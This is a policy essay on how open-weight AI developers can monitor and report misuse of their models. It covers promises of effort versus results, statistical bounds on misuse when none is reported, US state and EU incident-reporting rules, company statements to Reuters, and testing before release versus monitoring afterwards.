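A developer can promise an effort ("we will search malware collections for our model's name every month") or a result ("we will detect misuse"). An auditor can check a promised effort like this one by asking for the search records. The promise to detect misuse is broken whenever the developer misses a case, and nobody can count the cases it missed.

The Code mostly requires effort, in that signatories have to monitor "to gather information" but don't have to find every misuse. Companies may sound more confident in their own documents. In a sample safety framework published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, post-deployment monitoring "is used to detect unexpected misuse or hazardous capabilities". That wording fairly describes scanning a closed model's logs. If an open-weight developer copied it, readers could be misled, because they would reasonably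 assume that the developer's monitoring covered most of the model's use.

Open-weight developers can promise results that they control. For example, they can promise to answer every misuse report within three working days, or to ask a hub to remove a derivative that breaks the licence within a week of finding it.

Developers can also measure how well their searches work. Suppose a developer prepares 50 harmless test files that contain its model's name in various disguises, and a colleague mixes them into a collection of malware. If the search finds 40, the developer can estimate that it catches about 80 per cent of similar files. The NYU researchers who built PromptLock ran a similar test by accident when they uploaded it to VirusTotal, and ESET announced its discovery two days later. Neither test covers malware that nobody uploads.

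A promise of effort can also be worthless, because a developer could keep it by watching one online forum where nobody discusses its models. To make the promise useful, the developer would have to name the sources it monitors, state how often it checks them, and acknowledge that it cannot see most use on private machines. It could also publish its findings each year so that outsiders could judge whether it was looking in the right places.

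### A year without reports

If a developer does everything it promised and hears of no misuse for a year, misuse may still have occurred. The possible amount depends on the surfacing rate, which is the chance that the developer learns of any one case.

If the surfacing rate is 2 per cent, each case has a 98 per cent chance of staying hidden. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 148 of 148 cases stay hidden is 0.98 to the power 148, or about 0.05. A year without reports is therefore still compatible with up to about 148 cases at 95 per cent confidence.

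| Surfacing rate | Number of cases that would stay hidden about half the time | Most cases compatible with silence at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 | 597 |
| 2% | 34 | 148 |
| 20% | 3 | 13 |

For low rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same limit (3 / 0.02 = 150).

The calculation shows only that with more than 148 cases, the developer would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of hearing about one. It does not show that 148 cases probably happened, because the developer would also have heard nothing in a year with no misuse.

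At a surfacing rate of 2 per cent, one reported case suggests about 50 cases in total (1 / 0.02), and the 95 per cent limit rises from 148 with no reports to 235 with one.

The weak point is that the surfacing rate is unknown. Calculating it would require the total number of cases, including the hidden ones, which is the number the developer is trying to find. The 2 per cent here is only an illustration.

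The rate is also likely to differ between kinds of misuse, because published reports over-represent careless attackers and new kinds of attack. If, for example, 20 per cent of malware containing the model's name surfaced but only 0.5 per cent of scam emails did, a year without reports would be good evidence that there were no more than about 13 pieces of such malware, but there could still have been nearly 600 scam emails.

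Late discoveries also raise the limit. MalTerminal became public at least 22 months after its probable creation. If 2 per cent of cases are eventually discovered, but only half of those within the year, the rate for that year is 1 per cent and the limit is 298 cases.

Cases are also often not independent. If a gang sends 1,000 scam emails using one private server, investigators will probably trace either all of them to the model or none. The developer should then count gangs instead of emails, and a year in which it learns of no cases would be compatible with 148 such gangs sending 148,000 emails in total.

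A developer that searches harder for misuse may appear to have a less safe model than a competitor that doesn't search. Suppose its model is involved in 400 cases of misuse a year, and better searches raise the share it learns about from 0.5 to 2 per cent. It can expect to learn of eight cases a year instead of two, even though misuse hasn't increased.

### Reporting duties that begin with knowledge

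Laws on incident reporting could make this problem worse, because developers have to report only the incidents they know about. The main American examples are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

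| Rule | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| EU Code | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

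Both state laws define "deploying" a model to include letting others copy or modify it, so publishing weights counts. But they apply only to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer would normally have to report an outsider's misuse only if it contributed to a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An ordinary phishing campaign or a network of fake news sites would not qualify, even if the developer knew about it.

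Suppose a catastrophe occurs, and two developers have each published a model that the attackers might have used. Each developer has 72 hours to report to New York after it learns that its model was involved. The first examines the attackers' files and recognises its model after a week. The second doesn't investigate, and learns from a newspaper six months later that its model was also involved. Both can meet the deadline, but the second saves the cost of an investigation and avoids six months of difficult questions.

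Under New York's wording, a developer whose staff already have convincing evidence of an incident can't postpone the deadline by never formally deciding that one occurred. California's law has no such clause and doesn't define "discovering", so a court might have to decide how much a developer must know before the deadline starts to run. Under both laws, the deadline doesn't start to run when a developer should have known about an incident but didn't.

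A developer can hardly avoid hearing about a disaster of this size, but it can much more easily avoid finding out whether its model was involved. If the attackers used an unidentified open-weight model, a developer could compare the evidence with its model, but a match would start the reporting deadline. The reporting rules by themselves therefore give it a reason not to make the comparison.

Other rules have the opposite effect. Both states require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. In New York, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A developer that promised monthly searches could therefore be fined for skipping them, although this also makes it safer to promise something vague.

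The two laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knows it cannot see private use would take a legal risk by claiming that it detects dangerous misuse of its published weights. The ban gives it a good reason to promise a specific effort instead, because it can truthfully make that promise.

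The EU Code deals with deliberate ignorance more directly. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents. A signatory that looked at none of these would break its commitment, even if it never learned of an incident. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

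In both states, members of the public can report incidents themselves. A developer therefore gains less from not knowing about an incident, because the authorities may hear of it from somebody else. Both states also exempt developers' reports from public-records laws, which reduces the bad publicity that a developer risks by reporting.

Legislators have also considered what happens when a developer knows very little. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she issued a memo about amendments she had agreed with the legislature. The memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), says that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge".

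*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) interprets this allowance as a way to soften developers' liability by letting them hedge. That concern is fair, but the allowance is also realistic. If someone fine-tunes a model privately and uses it in an attack, the original developer may know only what the police have published. The final law's reporting section doesn't repeat the memo's sentence, but it requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could provide these and state what it doesn't know.

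The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do. The state laws count unauthorised modification of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and the bill drops that condition. Most open-weight licences allow modification, so ordinary fine-tuning would not count. But if a licence prohibited removing the model's safeguards, every uncensored derivative might be an incident, and the developer could find hundreds of them with one search of Hugging Face. Depending on what triggers a report, the developer might prefer not to search.

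The bill would also override the incident-reporting rules in both state laws and a similar rule in Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, which cites a summary by the bill's sponsor.

### What Meta and Microsoft told Reuters

In January 2026, after SentinelLABS and Censys published their count of exposed Ollama servers, Reuters asked several companies about the misuse of open-weight models (story carried by Carrier Management, 2026). Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibility for misuse and how people could report concerns. Its spokesperson instead mentioned the company's Llama Protection tools and Responsible Use Guide.

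Meta could have answered the second question easily, since the Llama 3.1 page lists an email address for reporting prohibited use. The tools and the guide can help people who want to use Llama safely. But whoever runs a server decides whether to install the tools, and Meta would not learn about misuse from either the tools or the guide.

Microsoft, which publishes the Phi open-weight models, gave a fuller answer. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads its AI red team (a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses), said Microsoft tests models before release. According to another copy of the story, on MEXC, these tests cover the risks of "internet-exposed, self-hosted, and tool-calling scenarios". The company also monitors for new threats and patterns of misuse.

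This is a believable promise of effort. Microsoft sells security software and owns GitHub, so it probably sees more traces of misuse than most developers do. But Kumar didn't say which sources Microsoft watches or how often it finds its own models there, so outsiders can't check how much the monitoring covers. Ollama did not respond to Reuters.

Reuters also quoted Rachel Adams, who founded and runs the Global Center on AI Governance. She said AI labs are not responsible for every misuse of their open models, because misuse is hard to anticipate. In her view, labs still have a duty to anticipate foreseeable harm, document risks, and provide tools and guidance. A developer could do nearly all of this before releasing a model.

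### Testing before release or watching afterwards

Some would say Adams's emphasis is right, because testing before release matters more than monitoring. Until a developer publishes the weights, it has complete control over the model. It can test a version without safeguards, give the model tools, and cancel the release if the results are alarming. Monitoring produces evidence only after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back, and often after somebody has been harmed.

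This weakens the Code's remedies. If a model's risks become unacceptable, signatories have to act, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it. An open-weight developer can restrict only future downloads, so it can't justify a risky release by promising to monitor the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment and for people getting around its safeguards. Both are likely with an open-weight model, so its developer has good reason to choose a wide margin.

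But developers cannot foresee every use through testing. A test can show that a model can rewrite a news article, as almost any language model can, but not that a man in Moscow will use this ability to fill hundreds of fake news sites. Software released later can also make an old model more dangerous. A developer that tested a model in 2024 could not have connected it to hacking frameworks that did not yet exist.

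The better choice depends on the kind of harm. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer needs to find out before release, because one success could kill many people and monitoring would probably discover it too late. But developers already know that their models can produce scams, deepfakes and propaganda, and need to learn how often people do this, in what way and against whom. Monitoring can answer some of these questions.

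Good testing also depends on monitoring. The Code requires developers to test a model with the kinds of tools and software that people are likely to use with it, based partly on how people already use similar models. That requirement covers only the uses a developer knows about. A developer that doesn't follow criminal forums and malware reports may test its next model only as a chatbot, and not with the hacking frameworks that attackers prefer.
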